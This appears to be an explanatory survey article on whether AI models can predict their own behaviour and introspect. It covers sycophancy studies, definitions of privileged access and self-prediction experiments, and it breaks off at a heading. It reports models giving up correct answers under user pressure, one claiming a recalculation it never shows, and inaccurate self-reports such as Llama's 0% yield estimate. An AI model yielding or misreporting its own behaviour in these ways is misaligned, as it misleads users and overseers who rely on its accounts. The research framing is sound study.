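# Self-prediction and introspective access in artificial agents

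## Agents, dispositions and four ways to answer a question about oneself

Self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own behaviour. A person makes one when she says she would hand in a lost wallet, and an AI system makes one when it answers a question about how it would act in a situation it has not met. Such an answer may or may not rest on introspective access, a route to facts about oneself through one's own internal states (researchers dispute the exact definition). Psychologists have argued about the human case for decades. For AI systems the question matters in practice because developers can test a system in only a small part of the situations it will face, and long, multi-step tasks are expensive to stage. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that developers may then turn to the system's own account of what it would do.

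An agent is anything that takes in a situation and responds with an action. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps situations to actions. A disposition is how the agent tends to act across a class of situations, expressed as a rate, such as refusing nine in ten requests of a certain kind. Belief is harder to define for a machine. Under the usual working test, which is behavioural, a model counts as believing a statement if it affirms the statement when nobody is pressing it either way. A self-report is any statement, true or false, that an agent makes about its own beliefs, dispositions or internal states. A self-model is whatever in the agent represents its own policy, abilities or states and can be used to predict them, and an agent can produce many self-reports without having much of one.

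### Language models in brief

Most of the agents in this literature are language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chat assistant is a language model used this way on text formatted as a conversation. The network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. One run through the network is a forward pass. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples; it changes the weights and therefore the policy. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its final answer. The model continues from all the text so far, so those steps are part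 of the input when it produces the answer. According to the primer *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), researchers first produced this behaviour by prompting, and current reasoning models learn it through reinforcement learning.

### Would it give way?

Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and also measured how often they did. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. After the model answered, a scripted user insisted that a different option was correct, and the researchers calculated how often the model dropped a correct answer in each subject. Separately, they described the situation and asked, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" give up the answer? Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, replied 0% for every subject.

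A transcript in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows a model giving way to a user's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, traces a simple program through 54 rounds of arithmetic and reaches the correct verdict. The user then states the opposite opinion fairly confidently. The model announces a recalculation but doesn't show one, and it switches to the other verdict with a new, wrong number. When Huang and Zhang replayed the conversation without the user's opinion, the model kept its answer.

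A changed answer is not always a failure, though. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) counts a change as "unsupported yielding" only when the first answer was correct, the pushback brought no new information, and the second answer was wrong. It puts cases where a model corrects a mistake after seeing evidence in a separate category. On the same arithmetic tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the sums, and under most of the pushback lines, 85 to 94% of the replies with visible working ended on the correct side. A question that asks only "would you change your answer?" does not distinguish this from what Haiku did.

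Blandfort and Pawar score forecasts mainly by correlation. If $p_i$ is the predicted rate for subject $i$ and $m_i$ the measured one, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar m$, the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}.$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall with the measurements, and a value near 0 means that the two have little or no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on the forecasts' overall level. If the true rates in three subjects are 20, 30 and 40% and the model predicts 5, 10 and 15%, then $r=1$, even though the forecasts are 20 points too low on average. Researchers therefore report the average error as well. For Llama's constant forecast of 0%, the correlation is undefined, because a constant makes the formula zero divided by zero.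 Blandfort and Pawar score such a forecast as zero because it does not rank the subjects.

### The problem stated formally

Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, apply this notation to language models by letting $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the next word. A whole reply $y=a_1a_2\dots a_n$ then has probability

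$$\pi(y\mid s)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Now choose a property $g$ of replies. In the pushback case, $s$ contains the question, the model's correct answer and the user's objection, and $g(y)$ is 1 if the reply abandons the answer and 0 if it does not. The thing to predict is the expected value of that property,

$$f(\pi,s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[g(y)\big],$$

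which is just the probability of giving way in that exchange. The self-prediction problem is to state $f(\pi,s)$ without first acting in $s$. Naphade and colleagues enforce the last condition by forbidding chain of thought. A model that may write freely could write out its reply and then describe it, which is acting first and reporting afterwards. One of their tests asks the model for, say, the fifth word of a reply it has not yet begun.

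A hypothetical question is itself a piece of text, so a model asked what it would do in $s$ is in a different situation, $q(s)$, and its answer comes from $\pi(\cdot\mid q(s))$. Self-prediction succeeds when that answer matches $f(\pi,s)$. The same policy produces both the answer and the behavior in $s$, but the definition of a policy doesn't require them to match. For example, a policy can always give way under pushback and always answer "never" when asked how often it does so.

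### An output, a rate and a state

"Would you give way?" can be a question about a single output. The exam question, the first answer and the user's exact words are all given, and the task is to predict the next reply. Even then, the right answer may not be a simple yes or no. If $f(\pi,s)=0.3$, the model gives way on some runs and keeps its first answer on others, so the best possible forecast is a 30% chance of giving way.

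More often the question is about a rate across some class of situations $D$,

$$F(\pi,D)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[f(\pi,s)\big],$$

and the answer then depends heavily on what $D$ contains. In 2023 Laban and colleagues found that a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models, a figure that Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) the same kind of question changed only 4 to 11% of answers, while false counter-claims changed 15 to 34%. The models and tasks differ between the two studies, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend.

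Huang and Zhang give a cleaner comparison because they kept everything fixed except the user's line. Their items in this part were moral verdicts on short stories, with no official right answer, and they measured how much the line raised the flip rate over a replay without it. A fairly confident contrary opinion raised the rate by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.1 for Haiku 4.5. A hedged challenge that asserted no verdict raised it by 4.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 21.7 for Haiku. Which of the two gives way more easily therefore depends on what the user says. The size of the effect also depends on how settled the answer was. The contrary opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25.5 points over all 240 stories, but by 91.7 points on the ten where the model's own repeated answers had been close to evenly split. A self-report of giving way "about a quarter of the time" could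 therefore be accurate for the whole collection but badly misleading for a close call.

A third question concerns a present internal state, such as whether the model is currently unsure of its answer. The target is some feature of the current activations, and no later behaviour has to follow from it, since a model could be unsure and still stick to its answer. Naphade and colleagues mark this difference by letting the function depend on the parameters $\theta$ as well as on the policy. Lindsey (2026) also separates the two in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and argues that a model's success at predicting its own outputs does not demonstrate awareness of its own processing.

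Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might be able to report a property of a single reply but not a rate over hundreds of situations. The forward pass that produces the reply represents the property, so a report can draw on it, but no single forward pass contains the rate. The rate is only implicit in the weights, in that running the model on every case would produce it. This is their interpretation and they did not test it directly, but it would explain why a model needs either a stored summary or some way of sampling its own behaviour before it can state a disposition. The pushback rate also covers only answers that were initially correct, so forecasting it well requires some knowledge of law or chemistry, rather than self-knowledge, to identify those answers.

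### Four routes to a reply

An assistant that says "I would give way about one time in ten" could have produced this answer by repeating a description it learned, imagining the exchange, searching a record of past exchanges, or reading a state it is in. The wording is the same in each case, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) points out that correct reports alone often cannot establish introspection.

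**Repeating a learned description.** Training text contains many claims about how AI assistants behave, including some about the model being trained. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. A model that has learned such a text can answer the pushback question fluently without using any information about how it behaves under pushback. Its answer will be right only if the description is true of that model and detailed enough for the case. The description may instead describe assistants in general, predate the last round of finetuning, or state an aim (Askell and colleagues add that Claude may not always behave as they intend). Llama's 0% looks like a learned description because it is what a good assistant would do, it does not vary by subject, and Llama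 also gave 0% when the question was about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you".

People seem to do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour from ready-made theories about what plausibly causes what, and that even their correct explanations come from theories that happen to fit. They also reviewed Latané and Darley's finding that people help a stranger in distress less often when others are present. People who were told about the experiments wrongly predicted that the presence of others would not affect them.

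That verdict now looks too sweeping. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes or films and then said how much each feature had counted. Their stated weights correlated with the weights that best fitted each person's choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The choosers estimated these weights better than observers who had seen all the same choices. Both papers mostly concern explaining past choices, not forecasting future ones.

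**Imagining the exchange.** An agent can run through the situation in its head. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the internal version, self-simulation, as computing the response one would give and then reading off the property in question. The imagined situation has to match the real one in every respect that affects the agent's response. This is hard for pushback because the assistant has to make up the user's words, and if it imagines the wrong sort of user, it will get the wrong answer even if its simulation is otherwise perfect. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B abandoned correct trivia answers for wrong ones 49.7% of the time after a plain "Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time after an emotional appeal. For Llama-3.2-1B the order reversed, with 37.8% and 52.4%.

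An agent may also be unable to ignore what it already knows. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each decision as the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Including race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's decisions by 3.85 on average. Asking the model to decide as it would have without knowing them should have reduced this shift, but it increased to 9.24. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shift increased from 1.34 to 5.46. Neither model is recent, so the effect sizes may differ in newer models.

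Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which lacks the information. If the prompt is properly edited, the copy's answer is the true one. But using the tool means running the experiment instead of predicting its result. On their own, the models called it in only 8% (Qwen) and 35% (GPT-4.1) of the cases where the instruction asked what they would have decided without the information.

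**Searching a record.** If the assistant has a log of earlier conversations, it can look up how often it gave way. A bare language model keeps no such log, so the surrounding software must supply one. The past cases must resemble the new one and come from the current version of the model. Someone must also label them correctly, which can be difficult. For example, the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" gives way even though it contains the correct answer, Mars. Aamir and Bin Adil found that simply searching the text for the correct answer missed enough of these cases to understate the rate of giving way by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. Anyone else who has the record can also use it to predict the assistant's behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model's measured history to a different model, the second model predicted the first model's behaviour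 at least as well as the first model did.

**Reading a present state.** The last possibility is that the assistant's report draws on something already in its activations that bears on the answer. The criteria in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) include that such a report describes the state correctly and would change if the state changed. If the pushback is hypothetical, there may be no state to read, since no user has objected yet.

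Aamir and Bin Adil searched the activations of two small models for a direction that separated exchanges where the model was about to give way to a user's objection from those where it was about to hold to its answer. They used activations from just after the objection and before the first word of the second answer, the most favourable moment for such a test. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random case of giving way above a random case of holding, so 0.5 is guessing. On questions held back from the fitting, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The same method scored a perfect 1.0 at detecting whether a user had pushed back at all, so in these models it could identify the objection but barely predict whether the model would give way. Larger models, other parts of the network or more flexible methods might give different results. The test also measured only what researchers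 could extract from outside, and a model's own later computation might use information that a single direction misses.

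## What counts as introspective access

Researchers who disagree about whether language models introspect often mean different things by "introspection". Suppose a model writes a sentence and then correctly guesses, from the sentence, one of the settings that produced it. This guess counts as introspection under one published definition but not under four others.

Most of these definitions come from an older idea in philosophy, privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) divides it into two claims: that people's knowledge of their own mental states is especially secure, and that they get it by a method nobody else can use to learn about those states. Few philosophers now hold the extreme form of the first claim, that people cannot be wrong about their own minds. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother because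 her therapist told her so. AI researchers have mostly adopted the second claim and turned it into a comparison, asking whether a model can find out something about itself better than an outsider can.

### Looking in, looking out and interpreting

On the traditional view, the private method is inner observation, in which a person attends to the mental state itself. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed nearly the opposite, in a passage that opens *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review of a book on the subject by Alex Byrne. To answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, Evans must consider the same facts, such as armies and treaties, that he would consider to answer whether there will be one. To learn whether he believes that *p*, he uses "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p". Philosophers call this method transparency, because one looks through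 the belief to the world. On a third view, people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Gilbert Ryle thought that self-knowledge and knowledge of others differ at most in degree, because each of us is always present to observe our own behaviour.

A language model could produce the sentence "I believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia" in three ways. It could use inner observation, in which some mechanism in the network detects a belief and describes it. It could use transparency, in which the model works out which city is the capital and puts "I believe" in front of the answer. Or it could use interpretation, in which it rereads what it has already written about Canberra and infers a belief from that. Transparency takes little extra computation, because the computation that answers "Is Canberra the capital?" can also answer "Do you believe Canberra is the capital?",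 as long as the change of wording doesn't change the answer.

It is less clear why transparency should produce self-knowledge. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) notes that turmoil in Eastern Europe is evidence about war but not obviously evidence about anyone's beliefs. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* points out that Evans did not say what step follows considering the evidence. A natural candidate is an inference directly from *p* to "I believe that *p*". The same inference would be unreliable for a stranger's beliefs, but it works for one's own because anyone who has concluded that *p* thereby believes it.

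Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that the transparency method may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one, and that it misses dispositional beliefs, which a person holds without currently thinking about them. The objection also applies to language models. If a model works through a question and then answers "I believe so", it has shown what it concludes now, which may differ from whatever guided its behaviour in an earlier conversation. Transparency also doesn't help an assistant predict whether it would give up its answer to an exam question under pushback, since no fact about the exam question settles that.

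### Five definitions for machines

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection by an outsider's failure. A model M1 accesses a fact F by introspection if two things hold:

1. M1 correctly reports F when someone asks.
2. A stronger language model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not report F.

M2 may be finetuned on the data or read it in its prompt. The definition does not specify how M1 accesses the fact. It only rules out the training data, and anything that follows from it, as the source. Binder and colleagues could not give M2 all of M1's training data in their experiments, so they gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour and assumed these were roughly as good.

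Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, set much weaker requirements. On their "lightweight" account, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process leads from it to the report. They deliberately leave out the requirement of privileged access. Their definition follows accounts on which people come to know their own mental states in much the same way as they come to know other people's, though they take no position on whether those accounts are right about humans.

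To Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, this lets in too much. Imagine that an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He reads it and says that he has a fever. His report is accurate and his fever caused it, but he has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues instead count a process as introspection if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. With $R$ for reliability and $C$ for computational cost, the model's process $P$ must satisfy

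$$R(P)>R(Q)\quad\text{for every third-party process } Q \text{ with } C(Q)\le C(P).$$

Under this definition, a process does not use more computation just because it runs on slower hardware. The process can also be imperfect, as long as it does better than an outsider could with no more computation.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an advantage over outside observers is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Their first condition is privileged access: the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reconstruct from the input alone. The second is second-order computation: the report must come from a representation of another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess". They add this second condition because every computation in a language model runs on hidden states. A model that classifies a film review as positive reads out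 its own activations, but nobody calls that introspection. They direct this argument at claims of inner observation in particular, and accept that introspection understood as transparency or self-interpretation would be easier to satisfy.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gives four criteria for when a model's description of its internal state demonstrates introspection. They apply to the response because a model might introspect without saying so. First, the description must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but ungrounded. Third, it must have internality, meaning that the state may not influence the description through text the model has already produced. Fourth, it must derive from a metacognitive representation,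 an internal registering of the state that exists before or while the model reports it. Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with a model whose neurons a researcher stimulates to push it towards the word "love". When the researcher asks what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to start an answer, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The report is true, but the model had not internally registered the state before it produced the word.

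### The same four cases

Two of the cases below, the digit and the multiplication claim, come from Binder and colleagues. The toy program picks a random number, stores it as *x* and prints it.

| Definition | "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" | "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" | A program prints its variable *x* | A model guesses its temperature from its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | No | Yes, if the training data don't reveal it | Yes, loosely applied | No, if M2 sees the text |
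| Comșa and Shanahan | No, as worded | Yes, if the weakness shapes the report as the model makes it | Yes | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | Yes, if no equally cheap outside method does as well | Yes, unless one excludes low-level states | No |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Only if the model represents its own ability | No | No |
| Lindsey | No | Only if the report would change with the ability and the model registers it internally | No | No |

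The digit is an easy case because anyone can do the arithmetic. But rewording it as "the second digit of my answer would be 6" makes it a claim about the model, and the lightweight account has trouble excluding that claim from introspection. If the network computes 36 internally and reads off the 6, an internal state has caused an accurate report.

Whether the model's claim that it multiplies badly counts as introspective depends on where the claim came from. If training included many corrections of the model's failed multiplications, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, so Binder and colleagues would not count it. The weakness is still a distant cause of the report, through those corrections, but Comșa and Shanahan require insight from the model's internal activity at the time of reporting, which a memorised sentence doesn't provide. One could test for Lindsey's grounding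 by training the model until it multiplies well and asking again. The definition based on computation is harder to apply here. An outsider who sets the model a few hundred problems uses far more computation than the model does on one short answer. But an outsider who knows that similar models multiply badly can guess correctly with almost no computation, so the comparison is informative only across many skills, including some where the model differs from similar models.

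A program that reports a random number stored in one of its variables shows that accuracy and causation aren't enough for introspective access. The report is always right, and the variable causes it. No outsider can recover the number from the source code, which is the nearest thing a program has to training data. Song and colleagues anticipate a similar case, a model with a shortcut to the value of one neuron. They say they could amend their definition to exclude such "low level" states, but they don't say which states count as low-level.

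Singh and colleagues take a more principled answer from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Printing *x*, for example, only uses *x*. Their neural network example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without representing the state as its own.

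This makes second-order computation hard to establish, because the rule and a real monitor could produce identical reports. Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test. They would find the evidence stronger if a supposed monitor responded to several kinds of abnormal processing, if later computation used its signal to hedge or adjust confidence, and if it could distinguish an intervention from a naturally large hidden state. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not directly show metacognitive representations. He tries to get around this by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought instead of what the thought is, since pushing the model towards "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes".

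In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman prefers tests in which the model matches its internal states to arbitrary actions, as in animal research, because a model could copy verbal reports from its training text. This addresses imitation, but it would not distinguish a monitor from the size rule, which could trigger an arbitrary action as easily as a sentence.

### Guessing the temperature

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The network gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software draws a token with probability

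$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is close to 0, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score. When $T$ is high, it picks unlikely tokens more often. The software applies $T$ after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the value. $T$ can affect the network only through the tokens the software picks.

Comșa and Shanahan chose the temperature setting because it has no human counterpart, so a model can't answer by imitating people's descriptions of their inner lives. They tested Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 in late 2024 at a low temperature of 0.5 and a high one of 1.5. When asked only to estimate its temperature, the model usually denied having one, and it sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. When the prompt explained that it was a language model with a temperature setting, it answered correctly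 at 0.5 but rambled at 1.5 without giving an estimate. In the last version, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on it and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW". It answered LOW at 0.5, after writing that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and HIGH at 1.5, after writing of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents".

For contrast, Comșa and Shanahan asked the later Gemini Pro 1.5 for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model has no means of doing. They consider this account imitation, but they consider the temperature guess genuine, if minimal, introspection. They chose the temperature replies as illustrations and note that the guesses were not always right, but they give no accuracy rate. With only two possible answers, a few correct guesses are weak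 evidence that the model can infer its temperature.

Song and colleagues ran a larger version in June 2025 on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They repeated each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 replies per model. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures. The models apparently based their answers on how odd the sentence was, which depended much more on the prompt than on the temperature.

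Their second experiment tested whether a model has any advantage in judging its own sentences. They kept only the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They then compared the writer's verdict with verdicts from the same model, shown the prompt and sentence afresh, and from different models shown the same material. Accuracy was no better than chance, and the writers did no better than the other models.

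The second result weakens the lightweight reading more than Song and colleagues stress. If the guesses are no more accurate than a coin toss, they fail on accuracy alone, whether or not the access is privileged. One possible defence is that the newer models may have left fewer clues in their text, since Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini Pro 1.0 because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's did. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

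A model could in principle infer its temperature from the scores it computes for every token. If the software keeps drawing tokens that the model scored low, the temperature is probably high, even in a sentence that was meant to be crazy. An outsider would have to run the same network over the text to recover those scores. A model that used them should judge the temperature used for its own sentences better than other readers do, but Song and colleagues saw no such advantage.

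### An outsider with a copy of the weights

The compute-based definition rules out introspection for any model when a third party has the model's weights and the text it is currently reading. The third party can run a copy on the same question, which reproduces the model's own process $P$ with the same amount of compute. The third party's options $Q$ then include $P$ itself, so the inequality requires $R(P)>R(P)$, which is impossible.

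The outsider may not even need the weights. Song and colleagues dismiss the temperature guess partly because a third party could prompt the model and judge the result. But an outsider who is allowed to prompt the model could also ask it for its self-report. Song and colleagues' clause about "special knowledge of the situation" might exclude a copy of the weights, but it can't exclude prompting without undermining their argument against the temperature guess.

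A better repair is to bar any outside process that works by getting the model, or a copy of it, to report on itself. The outsider can still observe behaviour and probe activations. This fits Song and colleagues' argument that introspection matters because it would let people bypass external evaluators. Even developers, who always have the weights, would gain a lot if they could learn as much from one question as from a thousand staged conversations.

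The repair does not work in every case. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may predict themselves by self-simulation, rehearsing the reply internally. For a one-word reply, an outsider can give the model the real situation and observe the reply, which takes about as much computation as asking for the prediction. Self-simulation then saves no computation, even if it easily beats a different model that has only examples to go on. Song and colleagues still cite this work as evidence of privileged self-access. That interpretation seems to require an outsider who is not allowed to run the model. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation is privileged access but say that it fails their second condition, because the model gets the property from an ordinary computation of the reply, not from a representation of that computation.

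*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by specifying what the outside observer can see. A model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it through them, while an observer who knows only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. The paper compares this to hunger, which a person feels but others must infer from her face, her words or physiological measurements. Under this definition, the existence of a copy of the weights doesn't affect whether access is privileged, because the observer sees only text. But privilege is then relative to the chosen observer, and the definition doesn't establish privilege over a developer who can inspect activations.

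People would face the same problem if brains could be duplicated, since an outsider could question the duplicate, but software is copied routinely. What the outsider must copy depends on the question. The weights alone are enough to test a disposition, but to recover a present state, the outsider must also reproduce the conversation so far and any tampering with the activations.

### Is there anyone to introspect?

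Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models lack a subject that could introspect, which is a more basic problem than lacking a good method. Introspection takes time, and it needs a subject who both has the mental state and judges it. Each step of a chat is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and a transcript that the system rereads connects the steps. Zakharova thinks this record is not enough to make a persisting subject, even on Derek Parfit's undemanding view, which requires only the right causal connections between psychological states over time.

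Comșa and Shanahan had anticipated part of this, since one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. They therefore asked for the elephant sentence and the verdict in a single reply, which they treat as one operation by one entity. They add that human memory is also error-prone and malleable. A defender can go further and accept a very short-lived subject. The revised version of *Missing the Subject* acknowledges this reply and cites David Chalmers's recent proposal to view the entity a user talks to as a "thread". The dispute matters more for whether a correct forecast counts as self-knowledge than for self-prediction itself, because a forecast can match a policy whether or not a subject persists between the two.

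Zakharova's second objection applies even to a short-lived subject. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about what she feels, but she can't sensibly wonder whether she is the one feeling it. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence lacks this immunity, because it could judge anyone's sentence the same way, and the temperature may not be its own. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song and colleagues found no advantage in a similar comparison.

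One reply is that this objection applies only to reports based on public text. A report that meets Lindsey's internality criterion draws on activations that no reader of the transcript can see, and experiments that plant a concept in those activations are designed to test for such reports. Comșa and Shanahan could also answer that if people know their own minds the same way they know other minds, machines should not be required to have immunity.

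The last objection is that the lightweight approach makes introspection too common. Zakharova describes a smart heating system whose thermostats measure the temperature in every room, adjust the heat and send readings to the owner's phone. The system monitors and reports its own states, but nobody would say that it introspects. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose definition Comșa and Shanahan build on, can reply that introspection must represent *mental* states, which thermostats lack. Zakharova answers that the same mechanism could represent both mental and non-mental states, so their definition would not pick out a distinct ability.

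Kammerer and Frankish do not count a scientist as introspecting when she works out her mental states by applying a theory to her own behavioural data or brain scans. A model that applies what it has read about temperature to a sentence it has just written seems to be doing much the same thing. A defender of the lightweight approach could therefore give up the temperature example and keep the definition, but would then have to say which causal routes from a state to a report count as introspective.

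## Predicting one's own answer to a hypothetical question

Binder and colleagues suspect that language models that successfully predict their own answers do so by self-simulation. In their example, a model might continue the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If a user instead asks for the second letter of the continuation it would write, and allows no written reasoning, the model has to answer "u" without first writing "Fuji". On their account, this happens in a single forward pass, where the middle layers compute the word the model would have written after the bare prompt and later layers use that result to work out its second letter.

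This can fail if the words around the quoted prompt change the reply. It can also fail if the model doesn't work out the relevant part of the reply early enough in a single pass to leave some layers for identifying the letter.

A model asked "What would your output be?" could ignore everything before the quoted prompt, respond as usual, and score perfectly without representing anything about its own behaviour. Tests therefore use questions about a property of the reply. Binder and colleagues ask for the first, second or third character or word, whether the reply starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a multiple-choice answer falls within a given set, or whether the chosen option is the more wealth-seeking one. Some of these properties are easy to guess. If 80% of a model's number completions are even, always answering "even" scores 80%, so predictions count as a success only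 if they are more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

### The 2024 experiments

Binder and colleagues ran the original experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded. They recorded each model's replies to a set of prompts, extracted a property from each reply, and finetuned the model to state that property in answer to the hypothetical question. They trained each model on about 30,000 examples, with prompts that included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries and colours, science questions, and choices about wealth and power. They then tested the models on six other datasets, including animal sequences, story sentences and MMLU. The properties stayed the same, so a model trained to give the second letter of its Wikipedia completions now had to give the second letter of the next animal it would name in a sequence.

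Before training, the models did about as well as guessing the most common answer. On the unseen datasets, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. In the published version of the paper, Binder and colleagues also report gains for Llama 70B, from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5, from 16.3% to 37.3%.

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model trained on the same kind and number of facts about it, about 30,000 examples. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B correctly 31.8% of the time, 17 points worse than Llama predicted itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, against GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, general ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap either. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy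 on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

The trained models also became better calibrated, although the training examples gave only the property of the single most likely reply. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfectly calibrated forecast of the second letter puts 70% on "a". After training, Llama's forecasts on animal sequences matched its actual probabilities fairly well. The average gap between the two fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but only to 21.3 with cross-training. Llama improved less on other properties.

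In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour. They finetuned the model on 1,000 ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them, and its replies to other prompts changed too. Where a reply had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had relied on a memorised self-description, its predictions would have kept matching the old behaviour, so this is good evidence that they draw on whatever currently produces the replies, even though most of them were wrong.

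The method failed on long outputs. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review, or the length of a reply. Self-simulation would explain this, since a pass that produces a story's first word may not determine the main character's name. Llama did learn to predict whether challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, with 74.5% accuracy against a 50% baseline, but it had no advantage over GPT-4o, which reached 76.5% after training on the same facts.

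The skill did not spread to new kinds of task either. Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, partly by asking it to predict its own outputs. According to Lindsey's summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at this. Binder and colleagues' training improved performance on the dataset's Predict Tokens task, which resembles the trained properties, but not consistently on the others. The training also did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

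### Is the model just skipping the "if"?

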